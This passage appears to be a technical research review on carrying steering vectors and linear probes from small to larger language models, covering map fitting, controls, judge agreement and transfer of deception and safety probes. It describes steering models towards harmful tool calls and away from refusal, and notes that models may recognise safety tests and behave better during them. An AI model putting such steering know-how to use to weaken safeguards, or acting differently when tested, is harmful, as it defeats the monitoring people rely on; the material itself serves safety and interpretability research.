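Fitting the map on the same texts that define the steering vector creates a different problem. If there are fewer texts than dimensions in a source activation, least squares without a penalty can usually reproduce the target's activation for every text exactly. Translating the source's difference of averages then only reproduces the target's native steering vector.

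This may explain some very close matches that *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports between three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 2's own vector for survival instinct raised the average probability of the matching answers from 33.86% to 60.00%, and vectors translated from the other two models raised it to 59.95% and 59.97%. Huang and colleagues fitted each map, without an offset, on the texts that define the vector. Their better evidence is that maps fitted on texts about one concept also worked for vectors for other concepts. Rebuilding the native vector cannot explain that result.

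A map can be useful for translating steering vectors even if it predicts activations fairly poorly. The maps that Sadeghi and Becker fitted on Wikipedia sentences explained 48–70% of the variance in the target's activations on similar text, but only 13–47% on texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The translated vectors for those two concepts still had 44–93% of the native effect. The poor fit may explain part of the shortfall.

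### Choosing the layers

Researchers usually match layers by relative depth, since layers at different depths do different things. Vitenko took a direction from layer 20 of 28 in the smallest Qwen3 model and added it at layer 26 of 36, 34 of 48 and 67 of 94 in the larger ones. The match doesn't have to be exact. In the 36-layer model, layers 22 to 30 gave similar results, though the effect at layer 18 was too weak.

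Bello and colleagues also recommend similar relative depths, but they mapped layer 20 to layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B Gemma and 48% of the way through the 9B. For the refusal test, they first looked for layers where steering worked in each model, then fitted a map between them. This seems sensible, because a transferred vector is unlikely to work at a layer where the target model's own vector fails. Armstrong and colleagues worked at the halfway point of most models but had to go three quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-72B, the only depth where its own refusal direction worked.

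A layer in the smaller model may have no single matching layer in the larger one. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a network to predict the activations in all of the target model's layers from those in all of the source model's layers, for 42 source-target pairs among models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Deeper target layers drew mostly on deeper source layers, but each drew on a band of neighbouring layers rather than just one. When the source was smaller than the target, the predicted activations scored 0.808 on one nearest-neighbour test, compared with 0.686 when the same network had to match layers by relative depth.

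The network is harder to use for translating a fixed vector because its layer weights depend on the input and it includes a nonlinear step. The offset argument no longer applies, and a vector's translation depends on the activation it is added to. Sudakov and colleagues avoid this problem by translating whole activations into the space where a vector or probe already exists.

### Using the output vocabulary instead

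*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to fit the map without running either model. A language model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it scores each one by taking the dot product of that token's output vector and the model's final activation (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The output vectors have the same length as the model's activations, so a map between two models' output vectors can also translate steering vectors.

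If two models share a tokenizer, each token has an output vector in both models, so the vectors can be paired by token. Lee and colleagues picked 100,000 tokens at random and used least squares to fit a matrix A that maps the source model's output vectors to the target's. They then multiplied the steering vector by A and added the result to the target's activations.

It is not obvious that this should work for a vector added in the middle of a model. Their explanation is that each layer adds to the activation it receives, so some of the steering vector remains at the end, where it raises the scores of tokens whose output vectors point in a similar direction. For example, they built a vector for preferring immediate rewards from layer 26 of Llama-3 3B. The output vectors closest to the opposite direction include those for "wait", "delay" and "future".

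For the translated vector to favour the same tokens, the output vectors should be arranged in roughly the same way in both models. To check this, Lee and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the output vectors of every pair of 20,000 tokens within each model, then correlated the results across models. The correlations were high for most pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but low for Gemma 2, for unknown reasons. Lee and colleagues tested steering only in GPT-2 and Llama 3. Bello and colleagues successfully mapped activations within the Gemma 2 family, so a poor match between output vectors doesn't mean that activations can't be mapped.

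They steered Llama-3 8B with vectors translated from the 1B and 3B models for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction). They measured how likely the model was to choose the answer showing the behaviour at a range of steering strengths. In most cases, the curves for translated vectors resembled those for the 8B model's own vectors. They also translated toxicity vectors between four sizes of GPT-2 and subtracted them while the models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The translated vectors usually reduced toxicity about as much as the models' own. As with the Gemma refusal test, these comparisons rely mostly on similar-looking graphs, so they don't establish what share of the original effect carried over.

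A variation on this method could depend less on a shared tokenizer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses directions that steer each model towards particular words. It fits a rotation between two models using some of the words they share, then tests the rotation on other shared words.

### What each method needs

| | Map fitted on activations | Map fitted on output vectors |
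|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Helpful, because it allows pairing token by token | Required |
| Paired text | Thousands of texts, or up to millions of tokens | None |
| Access to the target for fitting | Running it and recording its activations | Reading its output vectors |
| Number of maps | One for each pair of layers | One for all layers |

With either method, the researcher must also be able to change the target's activations while it runs.

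Fitting on output vectors is simpler and takes less compute, but it relies on the middle layers using roughly the same coordinates as the output. Fitting on activations doesn't require this, and it also works between models with different tokenizers if researchers pair activations only at the end of each text. This makes it the safer choice for most pairs of models, and researchers have tested it on a much wider range of pairs.

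Neither method necessarily takes less work than building the vector directly on the target model, which for refusal requires only a few dozen prompts. The map becomes worthwhile if a team reuses it for many vectors, or if the original vector took a lot of work to make. Translation made sense for Vitenko because building the direction first required training two models to convert activations into text and back, and translating it avoided repeating that training for each larger model.

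## Testing a translated steering vector: strength, controls and side effects

A translated steering vector can change a larger model's behaviour for reasons largely unrelated to the concept it is meant to represent. Almost any vector disrupts a model at a high enough strength, and a vector built from harmful requests may represent a related concept instead of harm itself. Bonás and colleagues checked for these problems unusually thoroughly in their work on harmful tool calls. The translated vectors clearly passed some of the checks, but the result of one control is hard to dismiss.

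### The PRISM experiment

The PRISM framework uses 108 scenarios, each with a user's request, system instructions and a set of tools. In one, the user wants to exclude job applicants who went to a public school or live in a poor neighbourhood. A response counts as a violation if it contains a valid tool call that would have real consequences and advance the harmful request, even if the accompanying text refuses. The test does not run the tools.

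There are three pairs of models: Qwen3.5 9B to 27B, Ministral-3 8B to 14B, and Llama-3.1 8B to 70B. Bonás and colleagues fitted each map on 1,024 harmless tool-use requests, so the map cannot simply have rebuilt the larger model's native vector from the texts that define it. They divided the scenarios into four sets:

- 35 for building the vector
- 16 for choosing the layer
- 17 for choosing the strength
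- 40 for the final test

Related requests and translations of the same request stay in the same set. The final test uses 40 scenarios in five languages, with four samples per prompt, which gives 800 responses per condition. The scenarios fall into only 19 families of related requests, so these responses provide much less information than 800 independent responses would. Bonás and colleagues therefore resampled whole families to compute their confidence intervals. They had also seen earlier results on the test scenarios, so the test was not fully held out.

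The test of steering towards harm used a system prompt telling the model to refuse unethical requests. The test of steering away from harm omitted this instruction, so there were more violations for the vector to prevent.

### Choosing the strength

One unit of strength is the typical spread of the target model's activations along the translated vector. Bonás and colleagues tried strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in each direction. They rejected any strength that lowered accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks by more than 5 percentage points or produced too many malformed or truncated responses. From the rest, they chose the weakest one whose effect was within one standard error of the best.

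The table gives changes in the violation rate in percentage points, with the size of the chosen strength in brackets.

| Target model | Steering | Unsteered rate | Translated vector | Native vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Towards harm | 0% | +76.01 (8) | +0.88 (4) |
| Ministral-3-14B | Towards harm | 0.75% | +3.62 (2) | +7.38 (2) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Towards harm | 4.38% | +27.50 (4) | +76.82 (8) |
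| Qwen3.5-27B | Away from harm | 1.00% | None selected | None selected |
| Ministral-3-14B | Away from harm | 18.57% | −7.65 (1) | −2.76 (0.25) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Away from harm | 48.36% | −35.15 (4) | −29.92 (4) |

The procedure selected no protective strength for Qwen because the unsteered model made no consequential tool calls in 340 validation responses, so there was nothing to reduce. We therefore don't know whether the translated vector would protect Qwen.

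Only two rows of the table compare the native and translated vectors at equal strength. At a strength of 4, Llama's native vector raised violations by 45.75 points, so the translated vector had 60% of the native effect, not the 36% calculated from the table. At a strength of 1, Ministral's native vector reduced violations by 10.54 points, so it had a larger effect than the translated vector, the reverse of their order in the table. At equal strengths, Ministral's translated vector had 49% of the native effect when steering towards harm and 73% when steering away from it. For Llama, the figures were 60% and 117%. There is no equal-strength figure for Qwen, whose native vector ran at half the strength of the translated one. That difference may account for part of the very large gap between them.

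Equal strength isn't always the fairest comparison, though. At a strength of 1, Ministral's native vector lowered accuracy on ordinary tool tasks by 3.39 points, compared with 0.77 for the translated one. A team choosing between the two would want to know which has the larger effect for an acceptable loss of accuracy. The best strength can also depend on how much data went into a vector. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples kept improving as the strength rose.

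Map quality did not predict these effects. The map for Qwen kept 24% of the source vector's squared length, compared with 59% for Ministral and 42% for Llama, yet Qwen's translated vector had by far the largest effect.

### Random directions

The simplest control replaces the vector with a random one of the same length. Bonás and colleagues tried three random directions in each larger model, and none changed the violation rate by more than 1.63 points, so the direction of the translated vector matters. In Qwen, however, the random vectors lowered accuracy on ordinary tool tasks by 3.83 to 7.33 points, more than the translated vector did.

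Outperforming a random vector is still an easy test to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular vector and so is unlikely to affect the behaviour much. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured how much a vector's direction matters by steering Qwen3-14B against sycophancy with 960 control vectors. It adjusted each vector's strength so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The random directions had on average 26.5% of the real vector's effect. Vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real one, which is an angle of over 70 degrees, had 73% of its effect. If this holds for other behaviours, a translated vector could have most of the native vector's effect while pointing in a very different direction.

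Random vectors are an even easier control to beat for PRISM because its maps can only produce combinations of the 256 directions along which the target's activations vary most. A random vector in Llama-70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers, has on average only 3% of its squared length in those directions. A fairer control would send random vectors from the small model through the same map. Luo and colleagues found that random vectors built from the eight main directions of variation had much stronger effects than fully random ones. The top 5% had at least 91% of the real vector's effect, compared with 56% for fully random vectors.

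Other experiments with random directions have had mixed results. In *Angular Steering* (2025), steering in a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.58 and 7.81 percentage points at two high strengths. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions were competitive with learned ones on six of 11 tasks when the strength varied with the context, so much of the effect evidently came from the choice of strength.

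### Shuffled labels and the "any tool call" vector

A stricter control uses the same data and recipe but the wrong labels. Bonás and colleagues swapped the violation rates between families of scenarios, then built a vector in each larger model as if the swapped rates were correct. If the real vector works because it captures what distinguishes violations from other responses, the vector built from swapped rates should fail.

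They also built a vector for making any tool call, harmful or not. The table compares all the vectors at the strength chosen for the translated one, again in percentage points.

| Vector | Qwen, towards | Ministral, towards | Llama, towards | Ministral, away | Llama, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | +76.01 | +3.62 | +27.50 | −7.65 | −35.15 |
| Native | Not tested | +7.38 | +45.75 | −10.54 | −29.92 |
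| Any tool call | +19.00 | +8.00 | +41.38 | −10.29 | −28.41 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.00 | −0.12 | +46.50 | +6.78 | −17.55 |
| Three random vectors | 0.00 | 0.00 to +0.12 | −0.50 to +0.25 | −0.50 to +1.63 | −1.01 to +0.76 |

In Llama-70B, the shuffled vector increased violations by 46.50 points, far more than the translated vector and about as much as the native one, so the correct labels added nothing measurable. This undermines the claim that the vector carries the concept of harmful tool use, since a vector built from wrong labels should not carry it. It doesn't show that the translation failed, because the native vector has the same problem.

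The shuffled vector may have worked because it happened to point in nearly the same direction as the real one, which is more likely than it sounds. Suppose a researcher builds a steering vector from three pairs of prompts whose activations differ by (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). The average is (3, 0). If shuffling reverses the third pair, the average becomes (1, 0), which is the same vector when both are scaled to the same length.

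Luo and colleagues show that this depends on how much of each difference lies along the average. For n pairs with differences dᵢ, let u be the average difference rescaled to length 1. Then the cosine similarity between the shuffled and real vectors averages about zero and has a standard deviation of roughly

A = √(Σ(dᵢ · u)² ÷ Σ‖dᵢ‖²)

In the example, A is about 0.96. Collecting more pairs does not necessarily make A smaller. In their sycophancy test, 25.3% of 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.80. Bonás and colleagues shuffled differently and drew only one shuffled vector per model, so the result in Llama may be a fluke. Reporting that shuffled vector's cosine with the native vector would help to settle whether it is.

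The average effect of many shuffled vectors can be misleading too. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested native vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj used 20 shuffled vectors as controls at each of 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, and their average effect was close to zero. But shuffled vectors point towards the real vector about as often as away from it, so large effects in both directions can cancel. Counting how many shuffled vectors do as well as the real one is more informative.

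The translated vector may also not be specific to harm. In all three small models, the vector for harmful calls had a cosine above 0.99 with the "any tool call" vector, probably because every scenario used to build the vectors contains a harmful request, so a response that calls a tool is usually also a violation. The two vectors also had similar effects in the 9B source, where the harm vector raised violations by 76.51 points and the "any tool call" vector by 72.50. Qwen-27B's own "any tool call" vector had a much smaller effect than the translated vector, but this doesn't show that the translated vector is specific to harm, because translating either of the source's vectors would presumably have given much the same result.

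Steering Llama-70B away from harm gives better evidence that the vector does more than control whether the model uses tools. It reduced the violation rate from 48% to 13% without changing the model's accuracy on 914 ordinary tasks that require a tool. A vector that only discouraged tool calls should have lowered that accuracy. The vector may instead affect the model's willingness to act on objectionable requests, which is close to refusal. The translated vector also had about twice the effect of the shuffled one in this test, so the evidence for a protective effect is stronger than the evidence for a harmful one.

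Researchers can also mistake an effect of a test's answer format for an effect of the concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering had an average standardized effect of 4.94 with the original answer letters and about zero when the letters were reversed. Researchers who test a translated vector only on two-option questions should therefore vary the answer format.

### Disagreement between judges

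The results above rely on one language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to judge which tool calls advanced the harmful request. For Llama-70B, Bonás and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 judge all 952 responses that contained potentially harmful calls. These two models' judgments differed on 58.93% of the responses.

| Judge | Towards harm | Change in points | Away from harm | Change in points |
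|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5.12% → 35.12% | +30.00 | 53.62% → 15.00% | −38.62 |
| DeepSeek | 4.38% → 31.87% | +27.50 | 48.36% → 13.02% | −35.15 |
| Grok | 2.50% → 13.88% | +11.38 | 18.25% → 5.88% | −12.38 |

The vector's protective effect ranges from 12.38 to 38.62 points depending on the judge, but the relative reduction in violations is much steadier, at 68% with Grok as the judge, 72% with Claude and 73% with DeepSeek. We can therefore be fairly confident that the vector prevents about two thirds or more of the violations in this test. We are less sure how many violations there were without it, because no people labelled the responses and so we don't know which judge is most accurate.

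### The cost to other abilities

The translated vectors changed accuracy on the ordinary tool tasks by between −2.19 and +0.11 points. The drops in accuracy were small, but the test covered only tasks in English. Every task also required a tool, so the test could not show whether a vector makes the model call tools needlessly.

A limit on side effects also protects only the abilities it covers. Raj chose strengths that kept the loss on three general benchmarks within 3 percentage points, then tested the steered models on mathematics problems that had not been used to choose the strengths. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points. The maths test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, but the result is still a reason to test abilities beyond those used to choose the strength.

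Strengths chosen to stay just within a limit can also exceed it on new questions. In the same experiments, the effect on behaviour was almost identical on the selection and test data, but the ability limits held less reliably. A setting passed on new data only if it still had a clear behavioural effect and the whole confidence interval for its loss of ability was within the limit. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 selected settings passed. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. Some of the failures may reflect the strictness of this test rather than a real loss of ability.

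Results on multiple-choice questions also did not always hold when models wrote full answers. There, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both slightly increased hallucination.

Bonás and colleagues tested longer tasks with working tools only in the small models. With the protective vector, Llama-8B carried out a harmful action in 41.75% of tasks, down from 59.50%. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to proposed tool calls, but there is no such test of a translated vector.

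### Whether larger models are harder to steer

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) built native refusal vectors for the 7B, 13B and 70B models and found that the largest effect of steering fell with size. Their fitted curve gives peak effects of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08. They fitted its three constants to only three models, so the curve is weak evidence about other sizes. They suggest trying stronger vectors in larger models as future work. Without that experiment, we can't tell whether the 70B model is less steerable or just needs a stronger vector.

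In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) found that steering Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models towards English improved the smaller models' answers in other languages more than the larger models'. They suggest that the larger models may have had less room to improve, or that their activations may represent languages less linearly.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite trend. In the Pythia family, steering worked for 5 of 23 concepts at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, and the average effect grew about 3.4 times. Most of this growth happened below 2.8 billion parameters, so small models may represent fewer concepts well.

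In PRISM's Llama results, the native vector at a strength of 4 raised violations by 19.67 percentage points in the 8B model and by 45.75 points in the 70B. But the 8B model already violated the rule in 54% of responses without steering, so its rate could rise by at most 46 points. As a share of the possible increase, the effects were closer, at 43% and 48%. Overall, there is no good evidence for a general rule about how model size affects steering, so a team should choose the strength by testing on the target model.

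### Copying vectors between models of the same shape

Sinii and colleagues swapped reasoning vectors, one for each layer, between sibling models without a map. The copied vectors' effects ranged from 0.94 to −0.34 of the gain from the recipient's own vectors. In the best case, they raised accuracy from 13.4% to 23.2%, almost as high as the recipient's own vectors did. The worst case was a small change in raw accuracy, a drop of about 1 point in a model whose own vectors added only 3 points.

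In all three model families tested, steering vectors transferred better from a base model to its instruction-tuned version than in the other direction. In the 1.5B Qwen2.5 models, for example, the instruction-tuned model's vectors gave the base model only 38% of the gain it got from its own vectors.

Whether a steering vector works in another model can depend on the prompt format. With a plain-text template, vectors from the base Llama-3.1-8B raised the instruction-tuned model's accuracy from 3.3% to 17.0%. With a chat template, they left accuracy at about 12%, although the instruction-tuned model's own vectors raised it to 26.1%.

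In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a steering vector trained for the last layer mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding that word to the end of the prompt improved accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. When a short piece of text can reproduce much of a vector's gain, it is a useful extra control.

### What a convincing test must contain

1. Fresh test requests. Researchers should not use them to fit the map, build the vector or choose the layer and strength, and should keep translations and close variants together.
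2. A native vector that works. The test should compare it with the translated one at a range of strengths, including equal strengths and the best strength for each within the same limit on side effects.
3. Many random and shuffled vectors, built on the small model and sent through the same map. If the real vector beats all n shuffled ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1). One shuffled vector can therefore never give a value below 0.5, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. Researchers should also report how closely the shuffled vectors align with the real one.
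4. Cases where the intended concept and its closest rival predict different results. Luo and colleagues tested a vector against sycophancy with users who were wrong and users who were right. It improved the scores for wrong users in all four combinations of model and measure, but preserved performance with right users in only one. In the other three, the vector may simply have made the model contradict people.
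5. Judges that agree with people. In the same work, an automatic judge scored 0.56 on agreement with human raters, well below the 0.80 that the researchers had required in advance.
6. The share of inputs that steering pushes the wrong way, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses as a measure of reliability. An average can hide these cases.
7. Side effects on tasks that played no part in choosing the strength. For tool calls, these should include requests that need no tool and harmless requests that sound harmful.
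8. If the result is negative, evidence that the test could have detected an effect. Researchers can mix the native vector with random ones to make vectors of known similarity, then find how similar a vector must be before the test detects it.

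## Carrying over probes

A team with a working probe on a small model can translate it to work on a larger model's activations, or retrain it on the larger model using the same recipe. Retraining requires labelled examples from the larger model, which translation does not, but it produces the baseline that a translated probe has to match. If a translated probe works, the two models must arrange some information in a similar way. A retrained probe can work without this similarity, since it requires only that the larger model's activations contain the information somewhere.

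### How a small model's probe reads a larger model

A linear probe gives each activation h a score:

score = w · h + c

Here w is a list of weights and c is a constant. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above some threshold. AUROC measures how well the scores rank examples, whatever the threshold. If two deceptive answers score 5 and 2 and two honest ones score 3 and 1, the deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe below 0.5 tends to rank the examples backwards.

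To apply this probe to a larger model, researchers fit an affine map from the target's activations to the source's, the reverse of the map for a steering vector. If D is its matrix and d its offset, the score for a target activation h_T is

w · (D h_T + d) + c = (Dᵀw) · h_T + (w · d + c)

The translated probe is therefore another linear probe, with weights Dᵀw and a new constant. For example, if D has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0) and w is (1, −2), the new weights are (1, −4, 1). With no offset or constant, the target activation (3, 1, 2) maps to (5, 2), and the old weights give it a score of 5 − 4 = 1. Applying the new weights directly to the target activation gives the same score, 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. The offset shifts every score equally, whereas for a steering vector it cancels. This shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, although the team may need a new threshold.

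Sadeghi and Becker found that probes and steering vectors need different formulas to transfer well, so applying the steering map to a probe's weights is a mistake. The two formulas give the same result if the map is a pure rotation.

### Model stitching

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between the two models in each of three pairs: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained each pair of maps together on 180,000 samples of web text, with a penalty if the maps failed to undo each other.

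The maps were tested by running the early layers of one model, mapping the activations, and having the other model finish predicting the next token. Mapping from Gemma 9B to 2B raised the 2B model's prediction error (its loss) by 8.3%, while mapping from 2B to 9B raised the 9B model's error by 39%. Mapping the small model's activations to the large model and back raised the small model's error by less than 1%, but the maps were trained with a penalty for errors in this round trip.

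They also translated sparse autoencoders. A translated autoencoder needs the downward map to read features from an activation and the upward map to rebuild the activation from those features. Without further training, the translated autoencoders reconstructed activations poorly. Gemma's left 42% of the variance in the 9B model's activations unexplained, compared with 21% for the original on the 2B model. For Pythia, the figures were 52% and 17%. One reason is that a translated autoencoder can use only as many dimensions as the small model has.

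Translated autoencoders were more useful as a starting point for training. In Pythia, training from a translated autoencoder reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute than training from scratch, including the compute used to fit the maps. This saving assumes that the team already has an autoencoder for the small model. A full training run took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations on the 70M model and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ on the 160M model, so even halving the compute for the larger run would save less than the smaller run uses.

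In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that respond to meaning, such as mentions of food, tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight classification datasets in the Pythia pair. An ordinary linear probe trained on the 70M model and applied to the 160M model's mapped activations was about as accurate as one trained on the 160M model. Probes that used only 1 to 50 autoencoder features also worked on most datasets, but transferred poorly on those about code and language. Retraining them on the same features fixed this, so the features were still informative but needed different weights. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the larger is only about twice the size of the smaller.

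Steering was much less reliable. In the Gemma pair, Chen and colleagues built vectors to make the model answer in another language and tested them on 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language. The table gives the percentage of replies in the intended language, which was at most 1% without steering.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
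| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulgarian | 31 | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Average of 20 languages | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

Vectors for Bulgarian and Czech failed in both directions, while German vectors worked almost as well as native ones. The 2B model evidently represents Hungarian, since its own vector worked on 72% of prompts, so the problem is more likely the map than the model. Languages more common in web text generally transferred better, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a map loses directions along which the text used to fit it hardly varies. French is odd because the 9B model's own vector almost failed while the translated one worked well.

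### Why reading may survive when changing does not

Chen and colleagues tested probes on Pythia and steering on Gemma, with different concepts, so these results aren't enough to conclude that probes transfer and steering vectors don't. Some of their probes also had trouble with language datasets.

Sadeghi and Becker made a fairer comparison by moving both probes and steering vectors between the same models for the same concepts. The translated probe kept a larger share of native performance than the translated steering vector in 11 of 12 cases. This is partly because AUROC compresses differences near 1. Suppose a native probe scores 0.97 and a translated one 0.90. The translated probe keeps 85% of the above-chance AUROC. But if the scores follow bell curves, the gap between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations, is only about 68% as large. Probes still did better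 in 9 of 12 cases when measured by this gap. The 12 cases involve only three models and two concepts, so they show only a tendency.

A probe can detect a property by reading anything correlated with it, whereas a steering vector has to change something that affects the model's behaviour. Suppose two numbers in an activation both rise when a model is about to give a false answer, but only the first affects what the model writes. A probe can detect false answers by reading the second number, but changing that number won't affect the answer. If a map preserves the second number and loses the first, the probe would therefore keep working but the steering vector would not.

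This difference exists even within one model. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98. As steering vectors, the best truthfulness probes had only 21–64% of the effect of a plain difference of averages when both had the same side effects on unrelated text. The difference of averages was a worse probe.

Moving a probe also requires much less of the map to be right than moving a steering vector does. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models support the same set of linear probes, the parts of their activations that those probes read are equivalent, even if everything else differs. A map for moving probes only has to match those parts, and errors elsewhere don't affect the probe's score. An error in a translated steering vector, by contrast, goes into the target model and can affect every later layer. Lee and Kondor used their result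 to move safety monitors from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a Mistral model of the same size without any labels from Mistral.

Vitenko's results seem to show the opposite. The translated steering direction worked at every size tested, but the 1.7B model's tools for turning activations into text and back were only partly successful at reading larger models, recovering 33–39% of the variance on the 8B and 30B models, compared with 63% on the 1.7B model. Rebuilding a whole activation is a much harder test than computing one score, so reading probably still works after translation only when it requires a small part of the activation.

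### Comparing models through shared examples

Researchers can also move a probe without fitting a map, by describing each activation through its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They run the same anchor texts through both models. If there are 48 anchors, every activation becomes a list of 48 similarities, whatever its original length:

r(x) = (sim(h(x), h(a₁)), …, sim(h(x), h(a₄₈)))

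A probe trained on these lists in one model can then read the lists from another.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used this method to test deception probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, whose activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Similarity was measured by cosine similarity at a layer 65% of the way through each model. Each model answered 24 factual questions both honestly and, when told to play a fiction game, falsely. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.933, ranging from 0.87 to 0.98. Nyoma also trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a bluffing game, and the reverse. When both the model family and the game changed between training and testing, the average AUROC was 0.821.

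These scores are surprisingly high, but the lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, so a probe could do well by detecting length. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match. Probes still transferred well between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87–0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 failed or reversed. The Qwen probe's AUROC on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning it scored almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler, so the padding may have caused the reversal. We therefore can't tell whether the original Phi-3 result reflected deception or length.

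A more basic problem is that the models lied because the prompt told them to, so the probes may have detected an instruction to pretend instead of an intention to deceive. All three models also have under 4 billion parameters, so the result has little bearing on whether probes transfer to large models.

Nyoma also tried steering Qwen with its own deception direction. Adding the direction to honest runs produced a plausible lie in 0 of 8 cases, and subtracting it from deceptive runs restored the truth in 0 of 8. Under a looser criterion, which only required the correct word to be missing, 8 of 8 cases had counted as successes because the steered model produced nonsense. Steering failed here without any translation, so a team should check that a direction can steer the source model before blaming a map for the failure.

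In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested anchors on a larger scale. They used 300 to 600 anchors and joined the activations from all layers into one vector, so they didn't have to match layers between models. On six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained safety probes to predict whether a separate classifier would label the model's reply unsafe. On requests from the BeaverTails dataset, native probes averaged an AUROC of 0.949 and transferred probes 0.864. On requests from the Toxic-chat dataset, the averages were 0.875 and 0.836. The losses were larger when they fixed the false-alarm rate at 10% and measured how many positive cases each probe caught, which is closer to how a team would use a monitor.

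They also tested a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama on the 70B model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for the 70B model's own probe. It scored only 0.682 on the 1B model itself. The probe may have learned roughly the right pattern from the 1B model's noisy activations and then worked much better on the 70B model, where the signal was clearer. A probe from the 70B model performed near chance on the 1B model.

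Anchors don't always make a probe transfer, even when the target model has the information the probe looks for. Transferred probes for predicting whether a maths solution would turn out correct had an AUROC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.785. But probes for identifying correct trivia answers transferred to the same model with an AUROC of 0.944. One probe transferring successfully is therefore weak evidence that the next will.

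Copying a probe's weights without a map or anchors usually fails. Bakker and Louizos copied probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, and the copied probes performed at chance. Copying can work between closely related models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that safety probes transferred unchanged from base models to distilled successors of the same width.

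### Retraining the probe at each size

Wu and Wei's results are the strongest evidence that retraining by the same recipe works at larger sizes. For judging whether statements are true, with a million labels per model, their fitted curve for Qwen2.5 is

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters and error is 1 − AUROC. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The 0.5B model needed about 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, and the 72B model only about 240. If this holds for other properties, a team that can collect a few hundred good labels on the large model may have little reason to translate a probe.

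The evidence on evaluation awareness is much less clear. Probes for it are meant to distinguish test prompts from ordinary-use prompts. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test could behave better during it. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used the same method to build probes for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they subtracted the average activation on ordinary-use prompts from the average on test prompts, using a synthetic dataset of 203 entries. They then scored the probes on 400 prompts from a different dataset and kept the best layer for each model. The best layer's score rose with model size, roughly as a power law.

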